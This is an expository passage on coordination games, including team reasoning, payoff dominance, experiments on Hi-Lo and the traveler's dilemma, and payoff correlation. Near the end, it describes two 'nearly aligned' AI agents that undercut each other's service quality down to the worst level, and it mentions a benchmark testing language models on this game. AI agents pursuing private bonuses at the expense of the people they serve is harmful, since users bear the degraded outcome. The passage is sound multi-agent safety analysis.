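These limits apply only if nothing distinguishes the players' roles. The callers' roles differ because one of them placed the original call. If both follow the rule "call back if you placed the call, and otherwise wait", they succeed every time. Lewis uses this example to show that whether two people are doing "the same thing" depends on how we describe their actions. The callers must take different actions, one calling and the other waiting, but they do so by following the same rule. They still need to choose the same rule, since "call back if you received the call" would work just as well.

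### Replicating the other player's reasoning

Lewis became interested in these games because of a puzzle about language. It seems obvious that words have their meanings by convention. But people can't have created all their conventions by agreement, because they would have needed a language to reach the first agreement. So he wanted to explain how people could coordinate without agreeing to. He thought they usually succeed because they have suitable expectations about one another, and he examined how someone could arrive at such expectations by reasoning.

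If Row knows what Column wants, what he believes about the relevant facts, and that he is reasonably rational, she can work through his decision as he would and predict what he will do. Lewis calls this replicating his reasoning. But in the driving game, one of the relevant facts is what Row will do, so she needs to know what Column expects her to do. He may be forming that expectation by replicating her reasoning. She then has to replicate his replication, which may include a replication of her replication of him, and so on.

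Lewis describes this using orders of expectation. Row has a first-order expectation if she expects Column to keep left. She has a second-order expectation if she expects him to expect her to keep left, and a third-order one if she expects him to expect her to expect him to keep left. In general, an expectation of order n + 1 is an expectation about someone else's expectation of order n.

Suppose Row somehow has the third-order expectation. She can reason that Column, who thinks she expects him to keep left, will conclude that she will keep left herself. He will then keep left, so she should too. The same reasoning would work from an expectation of any order, provided Row continues it long enough and each driver can rely on the other's preferences and rationality at every step.

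But the argument is equally valid if we replace "left" with "right" throughout. The drivers' preferences and rationality imply only that each will keep left if they expect the other to. More levels of reasoning add more conditionals like this, but none gives either driver a reason to begin with left. The reasoning yields an answer only if it starts from an expectation about what somebody will do, and that expectation has to come from somewhere else.

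Replication can't supply the missing premise because each person, without communicating, is working out the consequences of what he or she already believes. Lewis compares the reasoners to "windowless monads doing our best to mirror each other", a reference to Leibniz's self-contained minds, which nothing can enter from outside.

Suppose Row is sure that Column thinks there is a 51 percent chance she will keep left. He should keep left whenever he puts this chance above one half, so she can be confident that he will. A slight leaning at one level of reasoning becomes a firm expectation at the next. But if both drivers put the chance at exactly one half at every level, nothing in the reasoning moves them away from it.

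In matching pennies, the same kind of reasoning fails in a different way because it cycles. If Row expects Column to show heads, she shows heads. If he foresees this, he shows tails; if she foresees that, she shows tails too; and if he foresees that, he goes back to heads. Lewis discusses a similar cycle in a footnote, in which two people choosing between Minsk and Pinsk don't want to conform to each other's expectations. The penny players can escape the cycle by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, which secures them the value of the game. The drivers' reasoning instead preserves whatever expectation it begins with, so it would lead them to a good outcome if they had a common starting point.

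Lewis doubted that people often have expectations above about the fourth order, and he did not think they solve coordination problems by acquiring a seventeenth-order expectation and reasoning down from it. In his view, a situation that justifies a high-order expectation will normally justify lower-order ones directly. If these expectations all favor the same action, each gives an independent reason for it. A driver who has traveled around the United States and almost always seen people keep right can infer that the stranger coming towards her has seen much the same, and expects her to have seen it too. She couldn't have deduced this from the fact that they both want to pass safely. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), a formal reconstruction of Lewis's theory, likewise emphasizes the role of such inductive reasoning in maintaining conventions, along with that of salience,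 the tendency of some options to stand out.

### Does a common goal make two players one agent?

One might object that Row and Column are two decision makers in name only, because they have the same preferences over every outcome and every gamble among outcomes. We don't usually say that a person's two hands are playing a game with each other, so why say it of two people with identical aims?

If one person steered both cars by remote control, she could compare the four pairs of choices, find that left with left and right with right are equally good, and pick either pair. Row and Column can make the same comparison and agree that these two pairs are best, but each controls only one car. Row still has to choose a side, and each side appears in one of the best pairs. The two players therefore have to break the tie separately, and they need to break it in the same way.

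Nash proved that in any solvable game, we can give each player a list of strategies so that the equilibria are exactly the combinations that take one strategy from each list. Each player can therefore choose from her own list and ignore the others' choices. The two best pairs in the driving game cannot be described this way. Row's and Column's lists would each have to contain both left and right, and the combinations would then include the two mismatches.

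A defender of the objection could reply that members of a team should ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" In the driving game, the team's answer is to drive on the same side, but each driver must still choose which side. The reply is stronger in games with a single best outcome, where the team's question has only one answer.

The objection could also be that drivers who have the same goal and the same information, and who reason in exactly the same way, will end up on the same side. They will if their shared way of reasoning picks out a definite side, perhaps because one designer gave them both the same program. And if Row knew that Column would duplicate her choice, either side would be worth 1 to her, so it wouldn't matter which she took. But she would then know something about how Column chooses, and two people can want the same thing without knowing that about each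 other. Identical reasoning also doesn't always help. The two callers share a goal too, but if identical reasoning leads them both to call, each will find the line busy.

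## Is the best joint outcome chosen automatically when there is only one?

The two drivers can fail to pass safely because two outcomes tie for best and each driver has to break the tie alone. When a single outcome is best for both players, the problem mostly disappears in simple games, since nearly everyone aims for that outcome. But the standard assumptions of game theory don't imply that players will aim for it, and each explanation theorists have proposed adds to those assumptions.

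### The Hi-Lo game

The simplest example is a game that Schelling described and the economist Michael Bacharach later named Hi-Lo. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, illustrate it with two tennis doubles partners who have not discussed the next serve. The server can aim wide or down the center, and her partner must prepare for a return from one or the other. They are twice as likely to win the point if both choose wide as if both choose center, and they have no chance if their choices differ.

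| Hi-Lo | Column: High | Column: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column plays High with probability q, Row expects 2q from High and 1 − q from Low. Her best response is therefore High if q is above 1/3 and Low if it is below. Both playing High is an equilibrium, but so is both playing Low, because a player who switches to High alone gets 0 instead of 1. In a third equilibrium, each plays High with probability 1/3 and expects only 2/3.

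A larger payoff from High makes it easier to justify. If both playing High gave each player h instead of 2, Row would prefer High if it thought Column's chance of playing High was above 1/(h + 1), which is 1 percent when h is 99. But however large h is, Low remains the best response to a partner who is certain to play Low.

### Where the argument for High stops

Row might reason, "The best outcome for both Column and me is that we both play High. He knows this and he is rational, so he will play High. Therefore I should play High too."

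The last step is sound, since High is the best response to High, but the step before it has a gap. Being rational only means that Column will choose a best response to what he expects Row to do, and that is High only if he thinks the chance of her playing High is above one third. Whether he should think so depends on whether she has a reason to play High, which is what she was trying to establish.

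Colman and colleagues state two standard assumptions. The first is that the matrix, and everything that follows from it, is common knowledge. The second is that it is also common knowledge that each player maximizes her own expected payoff, given what she knows and believes. From these assumptions Row can derive conditionals such as "if he expects High from me, he will play High", but she can't derive that either player will play High. Suppose she plays Low because she is sure that Column will, and she thinks he will because he is sure that she will, and so on without end. These beliefs are strange, but neither player chooses badly at any level, given what they believe.

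Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that if a game has exactly one rational solution, that solution must be an equilibrium. Each player can predict the other's part in it, so each part must be a best response to the other. But both playing High and both playing Low are equilibria, and the argument doesn't establish that only one of them is rational.

Hi-Lo differs from the driving game in that its two pure equilibria have different payoffs, so a principle based only on payoffs could select High. No such principle can choose between left and right in the driving game, because their payoffs are identical. The dispute over Hi-Lo is about which principle to use and whether rationality requires it.

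### Payoff dominance as a principle of rationality

Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten made the missing step an axiom in 1988. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Under their axiom, rational players choose the equilibrium that payoff-dominates all the others, if one exists. This covers Hi-Lo and many mixed-motive games. It doesn't help in battle of the sexes, where the couple rank the two pure equilibria differently, or in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

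Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, object that the payoff-dominance principle gives no insight into the behavior it is meant to explain. Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded it as a temporary workaround. Harsanyi abandoned it in 1995, persuaded by Aumann's argument about games in which each player wants the other to aim for the best outcome, whatever she intends to do herself. Hi-Lo is not such a game, because a player who intends to play Low wants her partner to play Low too. Aumann's argument therefore does not refute the principle in Hi-Lo, but the principle is still an assumption without a justification.

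### Guessing what the partner will do

Another approach is to give Row an initial belief. If she has no idea what Column will do, perhaps she should treat High and Low as equally likely. She then expects a payoff of 1 from High and ½ from Low, so she plays High.

Colman and colleagues call this a fallacy. If the argument were valid, Column could follow it too and would be certain to play High, which contradicts the assumption that he is equally likely to play either strategy. The contradiction leaves Row's starting belief without support, although it doesn't count against High itself, which is even better against someone certain to play it. If Row had started by giving Column a ¼ probability of playing High, she would have expected ½ from High and ¾ from Low, and the same kind of reasoning would have led both players to choose Low. The argument works only if Row starts with a probability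 above one third, and common knowledge of rationality gives her no reason to do so.

Level-k theories avoid the contradiction by dropping common knowledge of rationality. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player a best response to level 1, and so on. (In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.) In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player chooses High for the reason just given, and each higher-level player chooses High because the level below does.

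These theories apply to any game, whatever the players' interests. They have two weaknesses as an account of why people reach the best outcome. If the payoff from aiming for that outcome and missing is low enough, a level-1 player avoids it, and players at higher levels do too. Every player above level 0 also believes that others think less deeply than she does, which can't be true of everyone.

Level-k theory has more support as a description of how people think, and researchers still use it. Some studies sort players by the reasons they write down. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), for example, players can earn a bonus by choosing the box one to the left of their opponent's. A level-1 player undercuts the choice she expects without realizing that others will be strategic too, while a level-2 player realizes that others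 may also be undercutting. Researchers could not tell these players apart in Hi-Lo, because both would choose High.

### Asking what "we" should do

In theories of team reasoning, which Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden developed in the 1990s, Row asks what the two players should do together, rather than what she should do given what she expects of Column. She ranks the four pairs of choices by how good they are for the two players together, finds that both playing High is best, and plays High. If Column reasons the same way, he plays High too. This method works in every game where one combination of strategies is best for the group, but not in the driving game, where two combinations tie for best.

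Gold and Colman distinguish two changes in this reasoning. The payoffs change because the player ranks outcomes by what is good for the group, and the unit of agency changes because she treats the group as a single agent choosing a combination of actions. In Hi-Lo only the second change makes a difference. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) points out that concern for the partner's payoff leaves the game as it was, just as kindness changed nothing for the drivers. Whether Row cares about the average of the two payoffs or their sum, she still needs a probability above one third.

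In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the payoffs can be enough to make players cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, players who cared about the average of their two payoffs would get 3 from mutual cooperation, 2 if only one cooperated and 1 from mutual defection, so cooperating would be best whatever the other did. But if a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 4, and mutual defection gives each player 2 instead of 1, the average when only one cooperates is 1.75. Defecting is then still the best response to defecting, and the players face a problem much like Hi-Lo. Gold and Colman say that equal weights turn the prisoner's dilemma into Hi-Lo, but this isn't true of their own example, where cooperating against a defector gives an average of 2.5 and defecting gives 1.

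Bacharach also allowed for doubt about whether the partner reasons as a team member. In his theory each player does so with some probability ω, and a team reasoner follows the rule that gives the team the highest expected payoff if all team reasoners follow it. Suppose that players in Hi-Lo who are not team reasoners play Low. Compared with the rule "play Low", the rule "play High" gains 1 for each player if both are team reasoners, which has probability ω², and loses 1 for each if exactly one is, which has probability 2ω(1 − ω). "Play High" is therefore better only when ω is above two thirds. So a team reasoner still needs a belief about how her partner reasons, though not directly about what he will do.

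Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how much a team reasoner should risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bacharach's team reasoner may cooperate with someone who is sure to defect, because their payoffs then total 4, compared with 2 if both defect. Sugden's team reasoner needs assurance that the others will do their part, and everyone must get more than they could guarantee alone. In Hi-Lo, a player can guarantee herself 2/3 by playing High one time in three. Both playing Low gives each player 1, which is more than 2/3, so in Sugden's later work an established convention of playing Low can count as a team solution. Gold and Colman note that this version of team reasoning no longer singles out the best outcome.

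Critics ask what a group's payoffs could add, since each player's own payoffs already include any concern for her partner. Colman and colleagues accept that this is a problem for the theory, but think it matters less in experiments, where the payoffs are money.

It is harder to explain why Row should think of herself as part of a team. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that an individual can recognize that a group she belongs to could achieve outcomes she prefers. Gold and Colman reply that whoever compares the outcomes must judge them by either the individual's goals or the group's, and that either choice already assumes an answer. They conclude that playing High is rational for a player who identifies with the group, but that she needs some other reason, such as a moral one, to identify with it. Hurley's argument does not settle the question even in Hi-Lo, where the individual's goals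 and the group's coincide, because Row gains from team reasoning only if Column is likely enough to play High. To decide whether to reason as a team, she must therefore predict what Column will do, which was the original problem.

### Players who reason alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the reasoning of players who recognize that they think alike "superrationality." He argued that two perfect reasoners facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should compare only the outcomes in which both do the same thing. Superrational players therefore choose High in Hi-Lo, where both choosing High yields 2 and both choosing Low yields 1, and Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation yields 3 and mutual defection yields 1.

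The argument applies only to games that look the same to both players. Drivers can't use it to choose a side of the road, and it doesn't help the two callers, who have to act differently. Kantian optimization is a relative of superrationality in which each player chooses the strategy she would want everyone to follow. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) describes it as more restrictive than team reasoning, because team reasoning can also justify an outcome in which the players take different actions.

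Critics of superrationality reply that if Column is like Row, her choice may be good evidence of what he will choose, but it doesn't cause him to choose it. In the prisoner's dilemma she still gets more by defecting, whatever he does. According to Gold and Colman, most decision theorists side with the critics. In Hi-Lo, by contrast, the better action depends on what the partner does. But two identical reasoners could both play Low, and each would be making a best response to the other. Knowing that their choices will match therefore doesn't give Row a reason to play High unless she also treats her own choice as if it settled both.

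Social projection theory, a psychological version of the idea, requires only that people expect others to resemble them. Suppose Row initially thinks that every share s of people playing High, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. If she chooses High, she counts her choice as a sample of one. The probability that the next person also plays High is then the average of s² divided by the average of s, or (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. She therefore expects a payoff of 4/3 from High and, by the same reasoning, 2/3 from Low. Colman and colleagues object that her choice can't be evidence until she has made it, so it can't be her reason for making it. They add that real people have plenty of other evidence about how others behave.

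### Experiments that separate the explanations

In experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, more than 96 percent of players chose High in Hi-Lo. All the theories above predict this, so researchers have to use other games to find out how people reason.

The 2008 experiments by Colman and colleagues involved 81 people, mostly students, who played for money. In the first, each option gave fixed sums to the player and to an anonymous partner. When the story was about raising money for charity, 59 percent chose the option with the largest total, which gave £5 to the player and £6 to the partner. Another 35 percent chose the option that was best for themselves, which gave them £6 and their partner £4. When the story was about a prize draw, only 23 percent chose the largest total and 54 percent chose the most for themselves. Sugden, in *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*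 (2008), objected that such games can't separate team reasoning from ordinary concern for others. Each option adds the same amount to the total whatever the partner does, so anyone who cares about the total will choose the option that adds the most, without thinking as a team.

The second experiment used five abstract games, in each of which both players choosing E was the only equilibrium but both choosing C paid each of them more. Here is the first, in pounds:

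| Game 1 | Column: C | Column: D | Column: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| **Row: D** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| **Row: E** | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

A level-1 player, who thinks her partner is equally likely to choose any action, picks the action with the highest average payoff. In Game 1 this is D, which averages 7, compared with 6 for C and about 6.7 for E. The last column of the next table gives the result of this calculation for all five games.

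| Game | Chose C (best for the team) | Chose D | Chose E (equilibrium) | Highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C and D tie |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

Most players chose C in every game, which the equilibrium doesn't predict. D and E were popular only when they had the highest average payoff, and otherwise neither got more than 15 percent. This fits Sugden's reading that some players were team reasoners and others followed cognitive hierarchy theory.

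Between 76 and 88 percent of the players who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. In Game 1, a player with that expectation could have earned £9 instead of £8 by choosing D, so these players weren't simply maximizing their own earnings. They may not have been team reasoning either. Switching to D would have cut the pair's total from £16 to £14, so a player who reasoned as an individual but cared about the total would also have chosen C if they expected their partner to.

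In 2014, Colman and colleagues tested more theories on 68 new participants. One was their own theory of strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which a player chooses as though her partner will foresee her choice and make his best response to it, which also leads to High in Hi-Lo. In four games with four actions each, every action matched a different theory. Level-1 reasoning matched 46 percent of choices, team reasoning 27 percent, Stackelberg reasoning 18 percent and level-2 reasoning 9 percent. Random choice would have given each theory 25 percent, so the team reasoning figure is weak evidence that anyone used it. In eight games with three actions, where some predictions overlapped, the adjusted figures were 37 percent for level 1, 31 percent for Stackelberg reasoning, 20 percent for team reasoning and 11 percent for level 2. A second experiment with 59 people gave similar results.

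Even the level-1 figures are open to interpretation, because players who merely avoided any action that might pay them nothing would have matched the level-1 prediction 47 percent of the time. Avoiding the worst payoff was also the reason that participants in the first experiment endorsed most. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, suspect that the games were too complicated for the players.

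In their own, simpler games, two players each picked one of three circles on a screen and earned money only if they picked the same one. In one game, two circles paid each player €10 and the third paid each €9. With nothing to distinguish the €10 circles, players who both aim for €10 match only half the time and earn €5 on average, so a team reasoner chooses €9. A level-1 player expects her partner to pick each circle equally often, so she chooses one of the €10 circles. Neither theory was consistently successful across 18 games. Team reasoning was more common when the team's best choice paid the players more equally than the alternatives did. It was less common when each alternative, taken separately, would have been better for both players, as in the example above.

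Faillo and colleagues also review an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich in which players tried to pick the same slice of a pie. One slice had a different color from the other two. In one version, this odd slice paid both players 5, while each of the others paid 6 to one player and 5 to the other. As team reasoning predicts, 90 percent chose the odd slice. In another version, the odd slice paid the two players 7 and 5, while the others paid 6 and 7, or 7 and 6. Only 7 percent chose the odd slice, even though it was still the only one the players could easily single out.

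The same difficulty arises in machine learning. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) discusses a game in which two agents are rewarded only if they pull the same lever out of ten. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together learn to pull one particular lever of the nine. If each of the nine is equally likely to be learned, two agents from separate training runs match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever.

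If team reasoning depends on identifying with a group, people who feel closer to their partners should do more of it. *Testing team reasoning* (2022) reports an online experiment in which an attempt to strengthen players' group identity did not have the expected effect. Players who felt closer to their partners did make more of the choices that team reasoning predicts, but the correlation was only 0.18. In a laboratory follow-up, 46 percent of strangers played a team reasoning strategy, compared with 21 percent of friends. The friends may instead have used what they knew about each other to predict their partners' choices.

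## How much do positively correlated payoffs guarantee?

The two players in Hi-Lo receive the same payoff in every outcome, but the interests of most partners in real life match only approximately. A common payoff guarantees something that even a very high correlation does not, so partners whose payoffs nearly always rise and fall together may not do nearly as well as partners with a common payoff.

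### Measuring agreement

Payoff correlation is the correlation coefficient between two players' payoffs across the outcomes of a game. If outcome i pays Row xᵢ and Column yᵢ, and their average payoffs are x̄ and ȳ, the coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The numerator is positive when outcomes that are better than average for one player tend to be better than average for the other, and the denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. In battle of the sexes, each player's average payoff over the four cells is ¾. The numerator is 1.75 and the denominator is 2.75, so r is about 0.64.

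Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves r unchanged, so nobody has to compare Row's units with Column's to calculate it. If r is 1, a change of units gives the players a common payoff, and if r is −1, the game is strictly competitive. (If one player's payoff never varies, r has no value.)

The coefficient depends on how much weight each outcome gets. If every cell counts equally, a mismatch that the players would never choose affects the coefficient as much as an outcome they reach every time. Suppose the couple will certainly go to the same film but haven't settled which one. The two remaining outcomes pay 2, 1 and 1, 2, and the correlation between the players' payoffs is −1. A couple who always meet could therefore reasonably say that they disagree completely, even though the correlation across the whole matrix is 0.64.

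### What a common payoff guarantees

In a common-payoff game, a best outcome is always an equilibrium. Let M be the highest payoff in the matrix, and suppose the players are at an outcome that pays M. If one of them changes her action alone, the new outcome pays her at most M. Randomizing doesn't help her either, because an average of payoffs no larger than M can't exceed M. So neither player can gain by changing alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits this "obvious point" to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who made it in 1972.

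Every finite common-payoff game therefore has an equilibrium in pure strategies, unlike matching pennies. The players can find one by taking turns switching to actions that raise their own payoff. Each switch raises the common payoff, which can't rise forever in a finite game, so the process must stop at an equilibrium. But that equilibrium may not be the best one. If both players in Hi-Lo start by playing Low, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay there.

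Finding the best outcome may also be impractical in a large game, so designers of teams often settle for a local optimum, one that no small change would improve. In general, a player might still gain by making a larger change alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* proves that this can't happen in a symmetric common-payoff game if all the players use the same strategy and it is a local optimum among shared strategies. For example, the best shared strategy for the two callers who lost their connection is to call with probability one half. This is an equilibrium, because against it a player gets through half the time whether she calls or waits. Both would still do better if one called while the other waited.

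### Undercutting from 100 to 2

The guarantee fails in the traveler's dilemma, a game that the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994 and described in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travelers, Lucy and Pete. Its manager doesn't know what the antiques cost, so he asks each traveler to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting the other. If the claims are equal, he pays each traveler that amount. Otherwise he takes the lower claim as the true price and pays each traveler that amount, plus $2 for the one who made the lower claim and minus $2 for the other. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

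Both would like to claim 100 and collect $100 each. But if Pete claims 100, Lucy can get $101 by claiming 99. If Pete foresees this and claims 99 too, she can get $100 by claiming 98. If they keep reasoning this way, they lower their claims one dollar at a time until both claim 2 and get $2.

The best claim depends on what the other player claims, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the best response. If Pete claims 50, for example, Lucy does best by claiming 49, not 2. The argument for claiming 2 therefore depends on what the players believe about each other, and it starts by showing that no belief justifies claiming 100. If Lucy thinks Pete might claim 100, then 99 is better for her, because it pays $1 more against 100, $2 more against 99 and the same against anything lower. If she is sure he will claim less than 100, let k be the highest claim she thinks possible.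 Claiming k then pays her $2 more than claiming 100 if Pete claims k, and the same if he claims less. So a rational player never claims 100. Once both players know this, 99 is the highest claim left, and the same argument rules it out. Repeating the argument rules out every claim except 2, so both claiming 2 is the only equilibrium, even if the players may randomize.

Their payoffs are nevertheless almost perfectly correlated. Let m be the lower claim and d be Lucy's bonus or penalty, so that d is 2, −2 or 0. Lucy receives m + d and Pete receives m − d. Bonuses and penalties are equally common at every level of m, which reduces the formula for the coefficient to

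r = (V(m) − V(d)) / (V(m) + V(d))

where V is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Across the 9,801 possible pairs of claims, V(m) is about 544.5 and V(d) about 3.96, so r is about 0.986.

But the guarantee fails by only a small amount. When both travelers claim 100, neither can gain more than $1 by changing their claim alone. In general, suppose each player's payoff is always within δ of some common payoff. At the outcome where the common payoff is highest, no player can gain more than 2δ by changing strategy alone, because the change can't raise the common payoff, and the difference between the player's payoff and the common one can improve by at most 2δ. That outcome is therefore nearly an equilibrium when δ is small. It may still not be an exact equilibrium, which allows no gain at all, and in the travelers' game a gain of $1 is enough to start the undercutting.

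### Two nearly aligned AI agents

Conitzer and Oesterheld use a smaller version of the game to argue that aligning each AI agent with people's goals isn't enough to make a system of agents safe. Two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service's overall quality, q, is the lower of the two levels. People care only about q. Each agent's payoff is q, plus 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if both chose the same.

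The best outcome for people is for both agents to choose 7, which gives each 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The agents keep undercutting each other as before, and in the only equilibrium both choose 0, the worst possible quality, and get 2 each. This is Basu's game with claims from 2 to 9.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the agents as almost perfectly aligned because their payoffs never differ by more than 4 from each other or from q. However, the correlation r between the agents' payoffs is only about 0.004, because the variance of the shared part (3.53) is almost equal to the variance of the private part (3.5). Each agent's payoff has a correlation of about 0.71 with q, so two agents can each be fairly well aligned with people while their payoffs are almost uncorrelated with each other.

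A gap of 4 is large when payoffs run only from 0 to 10. As Conitzer and Oesterheld note, adding more levels brings the agents as close to perfect alignment as one likes. The lowest level remains the only equilibrium throughout:

| Number of levels | Payoff correlation | Only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.83 | Both choose the lowest |
| 8 | 0.004 | Both choose the lowest |
| 20 | 0.71 | Both choose the lowest |
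| 99 | 0.986 | Both choose the lowest |

With only two levels, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The version with 99 levels shows that strongly correlated payoffs can lead to disaster, which the eight-level example alone doesn't show.

Researchers also use the game to test language models. *Coopshift* (2026) describes versions with 8 to 64 possible claims and a bonus that grows with the number of claims. The correlation between players' payoffs ranges from about −0.18 to 0.94 across these versions. Because the bonus is always larger than 1, the lowest claim is the only equilibrium of a single round in every version.

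### Why the coefficient does not reveal incentives

The next table lists the correlations for games discussed so far and for a stag hunt. In this stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts it alone gets 0, and a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

| Game | Payoff correlation | Equilibria in pure strategies | Is some outcome better for both than every equilibrium? |
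|---|---|---|---|
| Driving game | 1 | 2 | No |
| Hi-Lo | 1 | 2 | No |
| Traveler's dilemma, claims 2 to 100 | 0.986 | 1 | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.64 | 2 | No |
| Traveler's dilemma, claims 2 to 9 | 0.004 | 1 | Yes |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.6 | 1 | Yes |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | No |

A higher correlation between players' payoffs doesn't mean that they are more likely to have an equilibrium they both like. The best outcome of the stag hunt is an equilibrium even though the payoffs are uncorrelated, while the best outcome of the traveler's dilemma isn't an equilibrium despite a correlation of 0.986.

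The coefficient compares every outcome with the average of all of them, but Lucy's incentives depend only on how her payoff changes while Pete's claim stays fixed. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* divides the game into a local and a global one, which give opposite impressions. If both travelers must claim either 99 or 100, they get 100 each when both claim 100 and 99 each when both claim 99. When only one claims 99, that traveler gets 101 and the other gets 97. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a correlation of −0.83, and so is the game between any other pair of neighboring claims. These local conflicts hardly affect the coefficient for the whole matrix, because both payoffs depend far more on whether the lower claim is 10 or 90 than on who made it.

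The correlation can even change completely without affecting anyone's incentives. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a sponsor pays each player a bonus whenever the *other* player defects. Row's bonus depends only on what Column does, so it gives her no reason to choose differently, and the same is true for Column.

| Bonus if the other defects | Both cooperate | Only Row defects | Only Column defects | Both defect | Correlation |
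|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 1 |

In every row of this table, defecting gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The bonus changes how much the players like that equilibrium, but not how they should play. With a bonus of 2, the game is pure conflict, since the payoffs always add up to 6. With a bonus of 4, both players always get the same payoff, and mutual defection is the best outcome, as the proof requires.

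Correlation is more informative about games whose payoffs are drawn at random. Suppose two players, Row and Column, have 99 actions each. If all their payoffs are independent, the chance that a given cell is best for Row in its column and best for Column in its row is 1/99 × 1/99, so the 9,801 cells contain one pure equilibrium on average. If the players instead share a payoff, a cell is an equilibrium when it holds the highest of the 197 numbers in its row and column, so the average is 9,801/197, or about 50. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022) reports that, with positive correlation, the number of pure equilibria grows without limit as the players get more actions. *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* reports that the players' equilibrium payoffs in large random games also rise with the correlation. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*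 (2025) finds that, in games with many players, positive correlation makes at least one pure equilibrium almost certain.

These results don't apply to the traveler's dilemma because its payoffs aren't drawn at random. Its rules reward undercutting at every level, so it has only one equilibrium.

### How people play

C. Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt ran the best-known experiment on the traveler's dilemma, published in 1999, with economics students at the University of Virginia. Claims could be anything from 80 to 200 cents, and the experimenters varied R, the size of both the bonus and the penalty, from 5 to 80 cents. The theory predicts claims of 80 cents in every case, because the size of R doesn't affect the equilibrium as long as R is more than the smallest possible reduction in a claim. Holt's *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* describes sessions of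 about ten to twelve players, paired at random for each of ten rounds.

The correlations in the table assume that claims are in whole cents.

| R, in cents | Payoff correlation | Average claims over ten rounds, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 0.94 and 0.78 | Began near 180 and rose slightly |
| 20 and 25 | 0.34 and 0.14 | Stayed mostly between 100 and 150 |
| 50 | −0.51 | Began somewhat above 120 and approached 80 |
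| 80 | −0.77 | Began near 120 and approached 80 |

The equilibrium predicted later claims well when R was large. When R was small, claims started far above it and moved further away, so inexperience can't explain the difference. Claims also rose in a classroom session that Holt describes, where the average claim of ten teams went from 137 in the first round to 146 in the last when R was 10 cents. When the same teams then played with R at 50 cents, their claims fell to 80 after several rounds.

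Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that pursue only their own payoff to converge to the equilibrium. The students' behavior doesn't contradict this, since people may not learn the way such algorithms do. But it shows that repeated play for money need not lead people to the equilibrium.

R matters partly because players don't know exactly which claim to undercut. Suppose Lucy is a level-1 player who thinks Pete is equally likely to make any claim from 80 to 200 cents. Raising her claim by one cent gains her a cent if his claim is higher, but makes her more likely to pay the penalty and less likely to get the bonus. These effects balance at a claim of about 200 − 2R, so she would claim about 190 when R is 5, 150 when R is 25, and 80 when R is 60 or more. These predictions are close to players' actual first claims when R was small, but too low when R was 80.

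Holt prefers an explanation in which players make errors, but make them less often when they would lose more money. In his model, a claim becomes more likely as its expected payoff rises, but a player doesn't always choose the best one. If both claim 200, undercutting by a cent gains only 4 cents when R is 5, compared with 79 when R is 80. A player may miss the smaller gain and keep claiming high, which gives others a reason to claim high too. The size of the gain doesn't affect an equilibrium calculation, which depends only on which payoff is larger.

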